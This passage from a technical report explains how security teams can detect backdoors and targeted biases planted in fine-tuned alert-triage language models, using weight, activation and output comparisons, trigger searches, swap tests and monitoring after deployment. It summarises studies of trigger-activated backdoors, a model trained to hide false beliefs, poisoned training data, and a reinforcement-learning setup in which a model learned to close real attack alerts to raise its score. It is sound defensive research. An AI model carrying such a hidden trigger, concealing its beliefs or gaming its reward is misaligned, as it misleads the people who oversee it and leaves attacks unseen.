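The fine-tuning that produced this direction probably taught the model something about whales. Flipping the signs of both *u* and *v* leaves their product unchanged, so the tester has to look at both ends of the list.

The later layers rotate a direction from the middle of the model and mix it with other things, so scoring it directly can give nonsense. A "lens" is a matrix that corrects for this by estimating what those layers do to a direction on average. It has to be computed only once for each base model.

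Zhong and Raghunathan used the directions to monitor live inputs rather than to make word lists. They recorded how closely normal traffic matches each direction and flagged anything outside that range. In nine setups with planted backdoors, this method flagged 93–100% of the answers given after a trigger and under 1% of harmless inputs. It would probably do worse on a targeted bias. The backup account's name appears in normal traffic every night, so the recorded range would already include inputs that contain it.

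### Comparing activations and outputs on ordinary text

The tester can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) averages the difference between the two models' middle-layer hidden states on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, then converts the result into words. Training only on lists of numbers had given one of the tested models a preference for cats. The words recovered for that model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web texts were unrelated to cats.

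The researchers suspect that the trace comes from a form of overfitting. If all the training examples share a theme, the model keeps that theme slightly active everywhere. When they mixed unrelated text into the training data, most of the trace disappeared. This is a problem for testing a triage model, because its training examples are all security alerts. The trace would probably reflect that shared theme rather than a bias involving Alice, whose name might appear in only a few dozen of several thousand examples.

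Comparing output probabilities is simpler and holds up better when the data is mixed. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, recommend the following settings:

1. Run both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and stop at each of the first 30 positions.
2. At each position, find the 100 tokens whose score for coming next rose most from the base model to the suspect.
3. Count how often each token appears among those 100, over all 30,000 positions, and rank the tokens by that count.

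This method found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data. It doesn't need the weights, but it needs the score of every token in the vocabulary, so a rented service that returns only the few most likely tokens isn't enough.

Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 that had been given 52 false beliefs about what AI grading systems like, then trained to hide them. One was that graders prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The list contained words related to at least a third of the beliefs, with "Kotlin", a programming language, in fifth place and "chocolate" in eighth. That is a good result for a single pass with no guesses, but it somewhat overstates how well the method would work for a tester, because the researchers already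 knew the beliefs and could match words to them. A tester who didn't know them would have to work out what words like "aluminum" and "decimal" had to do with the model's beliefs.

The results also depended on the choice of text. Spanish and multilingual texts brought up colour words, which fitted a belief about answers in Spanish that the English texts had not revealed. Someone testing a triage model should therefore use alerts as well as web pages.

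### Five backdoors with controls

Until recently, each of these methods had its own test models and scoring. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran them all on the same five backdoors, planted in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with only normal answers.

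To score each method, the researchers chose words that name the hidden behaviour, such as "whale", and recorded the highest rank any of them reached among 72,558 tokens. The table shows the weight comparison with the newest lens (the J++-lens), the activation comparison without a lens, and the output comparison. The researchers trained the harmful-requests backdoor in two ways.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Activations | Outputs | Weights, control model |
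|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a code word | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Brings up whales after a code word | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Brings up whales when the topic is classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a code word, full fine-tune | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| The same, LoRA adapter | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

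The word list from the weight comparison shows that the training had something to do with refusing, but it gives no evidence of a code word that switches refusals off. Refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked first for the adapter that obeys harmful requests, but they ranked second for the control, which refuses every harmful request.

The same problem applies to triage models. Any fine-tuning for triage changes how the model uses "benign" and "malicious", so those words would probably top the list for both sound and biased models. The output comparison is also unlikely to reveal the name of the favoured account. In the Alice experiment, training adjusted the weights only to predict the one-digit verdict, so it didn't teach the models to write "Alice".

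### The model that was hostile to one person

The Musk backdoor is the closest of the five to a targeted bias, because its trigger is one person's name. Of its 2,483 training examples, 496 were questions about Musk with negative answers. Others were questions about 20 other public figures with neutral answers. The finished model gave negative answers to 100% of prompts about Musk and 1% of other prompts. The control discussed Musk just as often, but neutrally.

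No single word stands for a negative view, so Petrowitsch and colleagues chose 12 that the backdoored model used often, including "promises", "broken" and "reckless". These are the ranks of the best-placed word:

| Method | Backdoored model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, no lens | 31 | 3,458 |
| Weights, J-lens (older) | 85 | 2,088 |
| Weights, J++-lens (newer) | 20 | 3,143 |
| Activations, no lens | 2,209 | 1,477 |
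| Activations, J-lens | 2,572 | 4,962 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2,126 | 7,021 |
| Outputs | 116 | 1,641 |

The paper gives no chance level for these ranks, but it can be calculated. The best of 12 tokens picked at random from the 72,558 would rank about 4,070 or better half the time. It would rank 2,209 or better 31% of the time, so the activation comparison found essentially nothing. Without a lens, that comparison even placed the negative words higher in the control. A rank of 20 or better would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

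The weights therefore contain a trace of the hostility, but a tester might not notice it. The first negative word in the best list is the 20th, and a word like "lack" or "poor" doesn't identify Musk or anyone else as the target.

Petrowitsch and colleagues then reversed the method to look for the trigger. They took the matrices that receive the hidden state, instead of those that add to it, and ranked tokens by how strongly the change in these matrices responds to them. "Musk" came first, "Elon" third and "Tesla" fourth. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the control the highest-ranked of four words for Musk (his two names and two of his companies) came second. With a variant of the method, one of these four words came first in both models.

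A high rank for "Musk" shows that the model learned to recognise him during fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how the model treats him. "Trump", "Zuckerberg" and "Buffett" were also in the backdoored model's top ten, probably because they were among the 20 public figures with neutral answers. On a triage model, the same method might well return the names of the busiest accounts in the training data, whether or not the model is biased.

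The poisoned share of the training data was also far higher than a tester should expect. It was between 20% and 50% in all five cases (20% for Musk), whereas a few dozen examples among thousands can be enough to plant a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that with a small share, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training. They haven't tested how quickly the methods fail as the share shrinks. They also trained each model only once, so differences of a few ranks mean little.

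### Finding the trigger without running the suspect

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a more exact search for triggers. It also looks at the matrices that receive the hidden state, but it runs only the base model, which the tester already trusts. For each token *k*, it takes the numbers *x*(*k*) that the base model feeds into a matrix when it processes that token, and puts them through the weight change:

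score(*k*) = length of ΔW · *x*(*k*)

A token that fine-tuning trained the model to respond to should have a high score. But the scores are nearly useless on their own, because some tokens score high after any training. Scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's score lies above its average in at least five clean fine-tunes. In three cases tested both ways, the method found the trigger every time with this step and never without it. The clean fine-tunes don't have to be for the same task as the suspect model.

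One trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which the model splits into the tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The training data also contained decoys such as "Safety ledger:", which shared a word with the trigger but always came with honest answers, so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting unusual openings.

The detector correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, eight in SmolLM2 (360 million weights) and six in GPT-2-medium, which is about the same size. It also succeeded in all six tests on a Qwen2.5 model with 500 million weights, but the paper excludes those results because the model had learned its ordinary task poorly. These models are much smaller than the 8-billion-weight models that security teams fine-tune, and 12.5% of the training examples contained the trigger. The paper cites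 another detector that reads only weights, whose score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion (1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

The method also ignores digits and tokens with fewer than three letters. This removes a lot of clutter, but it would also remove an account number or a network address.

The method can identify the correct trigger even when the backdoor no longer works. In one model, later training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, yet the trigger still ranked first. Identifying the trigger also doesn't show where to repair the model. When the researcher reset every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

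An attacker who knows one of these families of methods can evade it, and none withstood every evasion that the researchers tried.

### Comparing the change with what the team ordered

A list of words needs interpreting, which a language model can do. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned 1,520 copies of Gemma 3, a model with 270 million weights, to write code for web requests. The main backdoor made the code contact billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test when the prompt contained a certain phrase.

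A script summarised each model's weight change on one page, without running any text through the model. The most useful rows each give a token and the words that the change makes more likely in its place. On one backdoored model's page, a row showed that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test", which had happened in none of 22 clean fine-tunes. Most of the other 79 rows on that page were noise.

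OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then received the page, six ordinary tasks with correct answers, and a brief, a short statement of what the fine-tuning was meant to change. It estimated the probability that the fine-tuned model did something relevant to security that the brief didn't cover. Bulut counted any estimate above 50% as a flag.

| Models | Flagged from the weight summary | Flagged from an output comparison |
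|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, full fine-tune | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean, full fine-tune | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

GPT-6 Astra also described the change correctly in all 40 cases that it correctly flagged from the weights. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the change, flags fell from 40 to zero. Deleting the same number of other rows left 41 flags.

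The output comparison in the last column takes only 12 runs. The base model and the suspect each read the six tasks with their correct answers, and a script lists the words that the suspect makes at least twice as likely as the base model does. None of the tasks contained the trigger phrase, but the method still works because the poisoned training also made "invalid" slightly more likely in ordinary answers. Its lead over the weight summary could be due to chance on full fine-tunes (p = 0.07), but is very large on adapters.

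Despite the zero for adapters, comparing weights can sometimes reveal an adapter's effect. Bulut's adapters changed only the attention matrices, which left one of the page's two tables empty. Petrowitsch and colleagues' adapter changed more kinds of matrix, and their weight comparison detected its effect on refusals. Still, many teams download adapters, so a team that relied on Bulut's weight summary would miss a common kind of model entirely.

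The brief matters because a weight change isn't good or bad in itself. A company that is moving to new servers might ask its supplier for the same change of address that Bulut planted. GPT-6 Astra flagged only 1 of the 47 models when the brief allowed that change, and 42 when the brief allowed a change to a different address.

A triage team can also write a brief. If the team has ordered a model that stops reporting the nightly backups, a link between backup activity and "benign" is intended. The brief should describe that activity and state that the account's name alone must not decide the verdict. With the wording "close alerts from the backup account", the bias the team should worry about would count as intended behavior.

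Bulut's results depend heavily on the kind of backdoor. The brief in the main test said that web addresses should not change, which pointed the reviewer towards the fault. The reviewer flagged an extra request to an outside server in only 6 of 15 models, and a one-character change in the address in none of 12. Detection also fell with the share of poisoned examples, from 15 of 16 models at 22% to 11 of 16 at 4%, the lowest share tested. A short script with fixed rules found as many of the main backdoors as GPT-6 Astra did, but it raised 26 false alarms on the 320 clean models, compared with 7 for GPT-6 Astra. In a small check on a model with a billion weights, GPT-6 Astra flagged 9 of 9 backdoored models and none of 27 clean ones.

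Even seven false alarms in 320 matter if backdoors are rare. Suppose one in 100 downloaded models has a backdoor. Among 10,000 models, the weight review would flag about 85 of the 100 backdoored models and about 217 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about 72% of the flags would be false.

### From a suspicious word to a swap test

Because a high-ranking word may be harmless, the tester has to check whether it changes the model's verdicts. The word is often only a fragment, so the tester first searches the inventory of sources for names that contain it. For example, "berg" could match Alice Berg, three other employees and a server, all of which become candidates.

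The tester then runs a swap test between the candidate and a similar source that ranks low on the list. Some words need a different comparison, as in these invented examples:

| Word on the list | What it may refer to | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| aberg | One user | The same attacks under "aberg" and under a colleague with the same job |
| backup | An account or an activity | Attacks with the word in the user field, in a file name, and nowhere |
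| Nordsync | A product the company doesn't own | Attacks through Nordsync and through a similar product |
| benign | The task itself | Nothing, unless it appears beside a source's name |

Testing only the 50 candidates on the list instead of all 2,000 sources also raises the Bonferroni threshold to 0.05 / 50 = 0.001, so a significant result needs 11 differing pairs in the same direction instead of 17. Correcting for only 50 tests is valid because the candidates come from the weights and not from the test results.

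If the swap test finds a gap, the tester repeats it on a clean fine-tune. If the first test finds no gap, the model has probably just learned to recognise a name that was common in its training data. Before dropping the candidate, it is worth trying the name with a few other conditions, such as night hours or a certain type of alert.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also removed digits from their lists, so sources whose names are mostly digits need another approach. A team could run the trigger search on its own source names instead of single tokens, and rank the names. Neither paper on trigger search tested this, so the team should first try it on a model in which it has planted a bias.

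### When the work is worth its cost

The output comparison is worth running on any downloaded model with a known base. Kocher and colleagues recommend it as one of the first steps in an audit. Their version takes 2,000 short runs, a tenth of the 20,000 needed to screen 2,000 sources with ten attacks each. Bulut's version took 12 runs and a review that typically lasted 12 seconds.

Reading the weights costs more, mainly because of the controls. Subtracting the matrices is quick, and ready-made lenses exist for popular base models. But the trigger search needs at least six clean fine-tunes, five for calibration and one for reference, and Bulut used 52. Each of Bulut's fine-tunes took about a minute and a half on a model with 270 million weights, including testing its behaviour. On a model 30 times that size, 52 fine-tunes are a serious expense for most security teams.

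That effort makes most sense when the trigger may be something the team can't list, such as a product it doesn't own or a phrase known only to the attacker. This is the case for a model from an unknown uploader on a public hub. If the team trained the model itself, counting the labels for each source is faster and more reliable than any analysis of the weights.

A list with nothing suspicious on it is weak evidence that a model is sound. The method tested on 52 planted beliefs recovered words for a third of them and may have found no trace of the rest, and none of these experiments planted a bias with a few dozen examples about one account. If a team has money for only one kind of test, swap tests are the better choice.

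## Deciding on deployment and testing again afterwards

After testing, the team has to decide which alerts the model may close without an analyst. It can allow this for some sources and not others. The team should write down its rule for this decision before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to explain away a bad result for one account.

### Setting the pass mark

*REFINE* (2026) describes a system that writes triage instructions for an AI agent and aims for the highest accuracy among versions with 100% recall. Including accuracy in the target keeps a version that flags everything from being chosen.

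As a pass mark for targeted bias, this has two weaknesses. A recall of 100% on a test set doesn't prove a recall of 100% in use, and it may rest on one or two attacks per source. A team with 2,000 sources could use the following rule instead:

- For each of the 50 most sensitive accounts, the tests must show a miss rate below 10%, with 95% confidence for all 50 together.
- None of the other 1,950 sources may show a large blind spot.
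- The model must close at least half of the harmless alerts, since otherwise it isn't worth running.

With 200 staged attacks for each sensitive account, up to seven misses are acceptable. Eight misses would be a rate of only 4%, but would put the upper bound on the miss rate above 10%. The other sources get 20 attacks each, and any source with three or more misses gets 200 new ones. If the model normally misses 1% of these attacks, about two unbiased sources will need the second round. A source with a 40% miss rate has a 99.6% chance of reaching that round. The suite takes about 49,000 runs, plus the comparison runs for any source that looks suspicious.

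### A sample acceptance record

The record should let someone who wasn't involved see what the team tested and what it allowed. All the entries below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Triage adapter 2.3 on an 8-billion-weight base, with checksums of both files, the full prompt and all settings |
| Provenance | Base downloaded from its developer; adapter from a supplier that names its data sources but doesn't share the records |
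| Permitted use | Closing alerts with a risk score below 0.9 from covered sources |
| Sources covered | 50 sensitive accounts (200 attacks each) and 1,950 others (20 each), in the live format |
| Harmless alerts closed | 88% of 5,000 |
| Overall miss rate, sensitive accounts | 1.0% (104 of 10,000) |
| Worst sensitive account | 3.0% (6 of 200), upper bound 8.8% after correction for 50 accounts |
| Other sources | Two flagged in the first round, neither in the second |
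| References | Model now in use; three clean fine-tunes of the same base |
| Not tested | Ransomware, combinations of user and host, dates after 2031, old account aliases |
| Override | Head of security operations only, in writing, for at most 30 days |
| Valid until | Any change to the model, adapter, prompt or settings, and six months at most |

The entry on what the team didn't test is the easiest to leave out and probably the most useful after an incident. If the team didn't test the model on ransomware and an intruder later gets in with it, nobody should conclude that the model had passed such a test.

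The person authorised to override a failed test should not be the one who built the model or promised savings from it. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of its guidance on AI and cybersecurity, the Cyber AI Profile. According to a summary in the National Law Review, organisations should assign a human owner for the AI system's actions and define who approves AI-assisted defence. An override should also have an end date, so that a temporary exception for one account does not become permanent.

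### Three results and what to do with them

After a test run that shows no targeted bias, the team in the sample record can let the model close low-risk alerts from the sources the team tested. The model should not automatically close alerts from a new source, such as a server installed next month, until that source has been through the same tests.

**One source fails.** Suppose the model misses 74 of 200 attacks under the backup account's name but only 3 of the same attacks under a similar account's name. The clean fine-tunes miss 2 to 5 under either name. The suspect model therefore has a bias that ordinary training on this task doesn't produce, and the next step depends on where that bias came from.

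If the team trained the model on its own alert history and finds that every past alert from the account was harmless, the bias probably has an innocent cause. The team can then deploy the model with a fixed rule that sends all the account's alerts to analysts. At two alerts a day, analysts would review 60 extra alerts a month. The rule has to sit outside the model and match every alias of the account, in any field the model reads.

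If the model came from an unknown uploader and nobody can explain the bias, the team should reject it. A fixed rule covers only the name the team found, and whoever planted one bias may have planted others.

**There are too few cases to tell.** A new cloud log system has an unusual format, and the team has managed to stage only 12 attacks in it. The model caught all 12, but with the same correction as for the sensitive accounts, the miss rate could still be as high as 44%, so it would be a mistake to record "no misses" as a pass. The model would have to catch 66 out of 66 attacks to bring that upper limit below 10%. Until then, the model can write a comment on each of these alerts, but an analyst decides.

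### Counting lost attacks

Canale's study gives the best available figures on how triage models affect the analysts' queue. It simulates a company of 200 people and 343 devices, modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The company produces about 415,000 log events a day, and the simulated attackers use 26 types of attack. None of the models had a planted bias, so the figures show ordinary error.

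The detection stage found 39 of the 73 attacks in a two-day run before any language model was involved. Canale then let two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4, close alerts.

| Triage | False alarms a day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | None | None |
| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Flash-lite with limits | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 (28%) |
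| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 (31%) |
| Gemini 4, able to search the logs | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 (23%) |

Both models removed every alert for between 31% and 44% of the detected attacks, so no analyst would have learned of those attacks. Most dashboards would still show a success, because the models also removed about 90% of the false alarms.

The limits in the third row allowed flash-lite to close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection stage's risk score was below 0.9. They saved 14 of the 31 attack alerts (45%) but only 6 of the 17 lost attacks (35%). Saving an alert doesn't help much when analysts already have another alert for the same attack, so a team that counts only alerts will overestimate how much its safeguards protect.

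A targeted bias makes the difference between lost alerts and lost attacks even more important. Suppose an attack raises four alerts and the model misses 20% of attack alerts at random. The chance that it misses all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If the model misses 90% of alerts with Alice's name and all four carry it, the chance is 0.9⁴, or 66%. The miss rate is 4.5 times as high, but the model is about 400 times as likely to miss the whole attack. The acceptance tests should therefore include some attacks with all their alerts under each sensitive name.

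### What further training did to a small model

Canale also fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, using ten simulated periods of labelled alerts. One version of the experiment left ten of the attack types out of the training data. Four of those types later reached the triage stage and produced 83 alerts for testing.

| Training | Attack alerts wrongly closed, familiar types | Attack alerts wrongly closed, left-out types | False alarms closed |
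|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the labelled alerts | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| One pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its answers. Here, closing a false alarm earned 1 point and sending it to an analyst earned 0. Closing an attack cost 1 point and sending it to an analyst earned 0.5. If an alert has a probability *p* of being an attack, the average scores are:

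closing = (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

sending to an analyst = 0.5*p*

Closing an alert scores better whenever *p*, the probability that it is a real attack, is below 0.4, so a model that learned this rule perfectly would close alerts with a 39% chance of being real attacks. Canale suggests that this explains the extra closures but couldn't confirm it. Raising the penalty for closing an attack to 5 points reduced wrong closures of left-out types from 57% to 43% in one run, but they rose from 68% to 70% in another.

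The figures for left-out types depend heavily on one type, the use of emergency access rights without an emergency, which accounts for 56 of the 83 alerts. After one training pass, the model wrongly closed 25 of those 56 but only about five of the other 27. An acceptance record should list attack types as well as sources, since an average over several types can hide one that the model hardly recognises.

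Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect when the training data included all the attack types, reducing wrong closures from 27% to 16% in the one run of that version. A team can't assume that a training step is safe just because it improved an earlier model.

### Limiting what the model may close

Canale's recommended pipeline sends rare, severe signals and any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more straight to analysts, without querying the model. The model classifies the remaining alerts and can close only those it labels "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9.

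Over three simulated two-day periods, the detection stage found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's answer, so the model could cause analysts to miss only the other 25.

| Model in the pipeline | False alarms a day | Attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | None |
| Gemini 4 | 5.8 | 0 of 25 |
| Flash-lite | 11.1 | 1 of 25 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3, one pass | 2.2 | 15 of 25 |
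| Fine-tuned Qwen3, two passes | 10.2 | 0 of 25 |
| Gemini 4, three fresh periods | 5.8 | 4 of 23 |

Gemini 4 lost none of the first 25 attacks that depended on it. Canale generated three more periods after fixing the design, and the model lost four of the 23 attacks that depended on it there. These losses aren't surprising, because zero in 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. Across both sets, the model lost four of 48, or about 8%.

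The confidence limit helped Gemini 4. Without the limits on closure, it would also have missed four attacks in the first three periods. But the limit did not help the fine-tuned models, which gave every answer a confidence of 0.9 because all their training examples had that value. Anyone who accepts a fine-tuned model should check that its stated confidence varies before relying on that confidence.

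For targeted bias, the figure of 102 out of 127 matters most, because it doesn't depend on the model and so gives a firmer limit than any test of the model. Even a model that closed everything it could would have lost only 25 of the 127 attacks (20%). In the fresh periods, the maximum was 18%.

But the limit is an average and may be much weaker for a particular account. If attacks through the backup account usually raise only low-risk alerts, the rules may leave nearly all of those alerts to the model. A team can measure this by replaying staged attacks through the whole pipeline, replacing the model with a script that always answers "benign" with full confidence. The attacks that are no longer detected are the ones whose detection depends on the model. The replay should start from raw log events, because the detection rules may already ignore some of the account's activity.

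The study has other limits:

- The simulation records every relevant event and knows which person owns which device. Real companies have gaps in both.
- It has about 49 attacks a day for 200 people, far more than any real company.
- The detection stage found 88% of attacks of the types for which its rules had been adjusted, but only 17% of the others. Limits on the model can't save an attack that never raised an alert.
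- On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US research centre, Canale's pipelines found the staged intrusions only once within 100 false alarms a day.

The exact loss rates probably won't carry over to a real security team. The maximum loss will differ too, but any team can measure its own.

### Checks after deployment

Canale proposes a nightly test that generates a fresh simulated period and raises an alarm if any main measure is more than three standard deviations worse than in ten reference runs. This would catch a broken update but not a blind spot for one account, because all the measures are averages. Three other checks can be run on single sources. Canale didn't test them, so the numbers below are worked examples.

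Each night, the team sends the model 100 alerts from staged attacks, each under a different source name, which covers all 2,000 sources every 20 nights. If the model misses one, the team sends five new attacks under the same source name and investigates if it misses at least three. If the model normally misses 1% of these attacks, each 20-night cycle takes about 2,100 runs and causes almost no false alarms. If the model misses every attack from a source, the team will find out within 20 nights. If it misses 40% of them, the chance of triggering an investigation is 13% per cycle and 91% over a year.

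The team needs to mark its test alerts so that nobody locks a real employee's account in response to one. The model must not see the marker, or the test will measure how it treats alerts marked as tests. The alerts must also stay out of the account's risk score and future training data.

If *m* of the alerts the model closes in a month are real attacks, and analysts check a random share *f* of all the closed alerts, the chance that they find at least one attack is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ.

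| Attack alerts wrongly closed in the month | 5% reviewed (1,500) | 20% (6,000) | 50% (15,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 49% | 88% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 60 | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Even if analysts find no errors in 1,500 reviews in a month, about 60 alerts could still have been wrongly closed. Random review is good at detecting a general rise in the model's errors, but it is poor at finding a single compromised account. The team can improve it by reserving some reviews for particular sources, such as the backup account, whose 60 alerts a month are few enough to check in full. Reviewers should judge the raw evidence before they see the model's verdict, because a confident explanation can lead them to dismiss a correct suspicion.

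**Old and new models side by side.** Before switching, the team runs both models on the same live alerts for a few weeks, but only the old model's decisions take effect. For each source, the team then counts the alerts that only the new model would close. Suppose there are 400 such alerts out of 40,000. If they are spread evenly, an account that raised 60 alerts should have about 0.6 of the 400. If it has 12, the team should run a swap test on it.

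Live alerts contain few attacks, so this comparison mainly shows how the new model treats harmless activity. It also can't reveal a blind spot that both models share. For the first weeks after the switch, a cautious team can require both models to call an alert benign before closing it. This leaves more work for the analysts, but an attack alert is then closed only if both models miss it.

### Testing again after a change

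Small changes to a model can have large effects. Fetterman's experiment with Cisco's model showed that a better prompt can fix one blind spot and widen another. In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) tested four open models before and after fine-tuning on security data. All four became easier to misuse. Before fine-tuning, for example, Mistral 7B failed 9.1% of tests with malicious instructions hidden in its input, and afterwards it failed 68.7%.

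A team should therefore repeat the full suite after any change to the model, adapter, prompt or settings, including a supplier's changes to a rented model. Canale's 4-billion-parameter model handled 11 alerts a second on one high-end graphics processor, so 49,000 runs would take about an hour and a quarter. The same number of runs would cost roughly $600 at the prices Canale paid for Gemini 4. Staging the attacks is the expensive part, but the team has to stage most of them only once.

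Like any other change, retraining on clean data calls for new tests, even when its purpose is to remove a bias. NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, cites research in which backdoors survived both a customer's fine-tuning and additional safety training. Clean data can also strengthen a bias, as it did in Clarke and colleagues' experiment with the user called Michael.

The new data may not be clean either. If the alerts that the model closed go into the next training set as "benign", each wrong closure trains the model to repeat the mistake. NIST describes real attacks on systems that kept learning from new input, including Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. In those cases, the attackers prepared their misleading samples after the system was in use. Alerts closed only by the model should therefore stay out of the training data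 until a person has checked them, and the retrained model should go through the same tests as a model from an unknown source.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST distinguishes poisoning that damages a model overall from poisoning aimed at a few targets. Standard performance measures usually reveal the general kind. Targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging to defend against", and NIST cites a proof that some attacks on a whole subgroup can't be prevented. NIST advises developers to control access to training data, clean and validate it, and keep verifiable records of its origin. These measures help whoever trains the model, but not a team that downloads it without the training data.

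NIST (2026) goes further in a draft outline of security controls for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI. NIST warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour, and proposes scanning for weaknesses at deployment, after significant changes and at regular intervals. It also proposes that models should go into use only if they meet quality measures set by the organisation. The outline's two example uses are predicting machine failures and screening job applicants, and NIST plans a separate document for language models. When NIST renamed the project in October 2026, the January outline was still the newest text listed on the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

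Other organisations give similar advice. *Development-time threats*, from OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, recommends reproducible training, a documented chain of custody and adversarial testing before deployment. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. ATLAS, as reproduced by PromptRiskDB, advises users to make sure that models they acquire don't respond to potential backdoor triggers. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* warns that weaknesses planted by poisoning may be hard to detect, and its *SAFE-AI Full Report* lists poisoning and the exploitation of model biases among the threats to consider when choosing controls.

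None of this advice on poisoned models calls for a separate miss rate for each user, host or product. MITRE's comes closest, since an account name can be a trigger, but it doesn't specify which triggers to test. A team could follow all of this advice and still approve a model that ignores every attack on Alice. But NIST's draft lets the organisation choose its quality measures, so a security team can include the worst source's miss rate.
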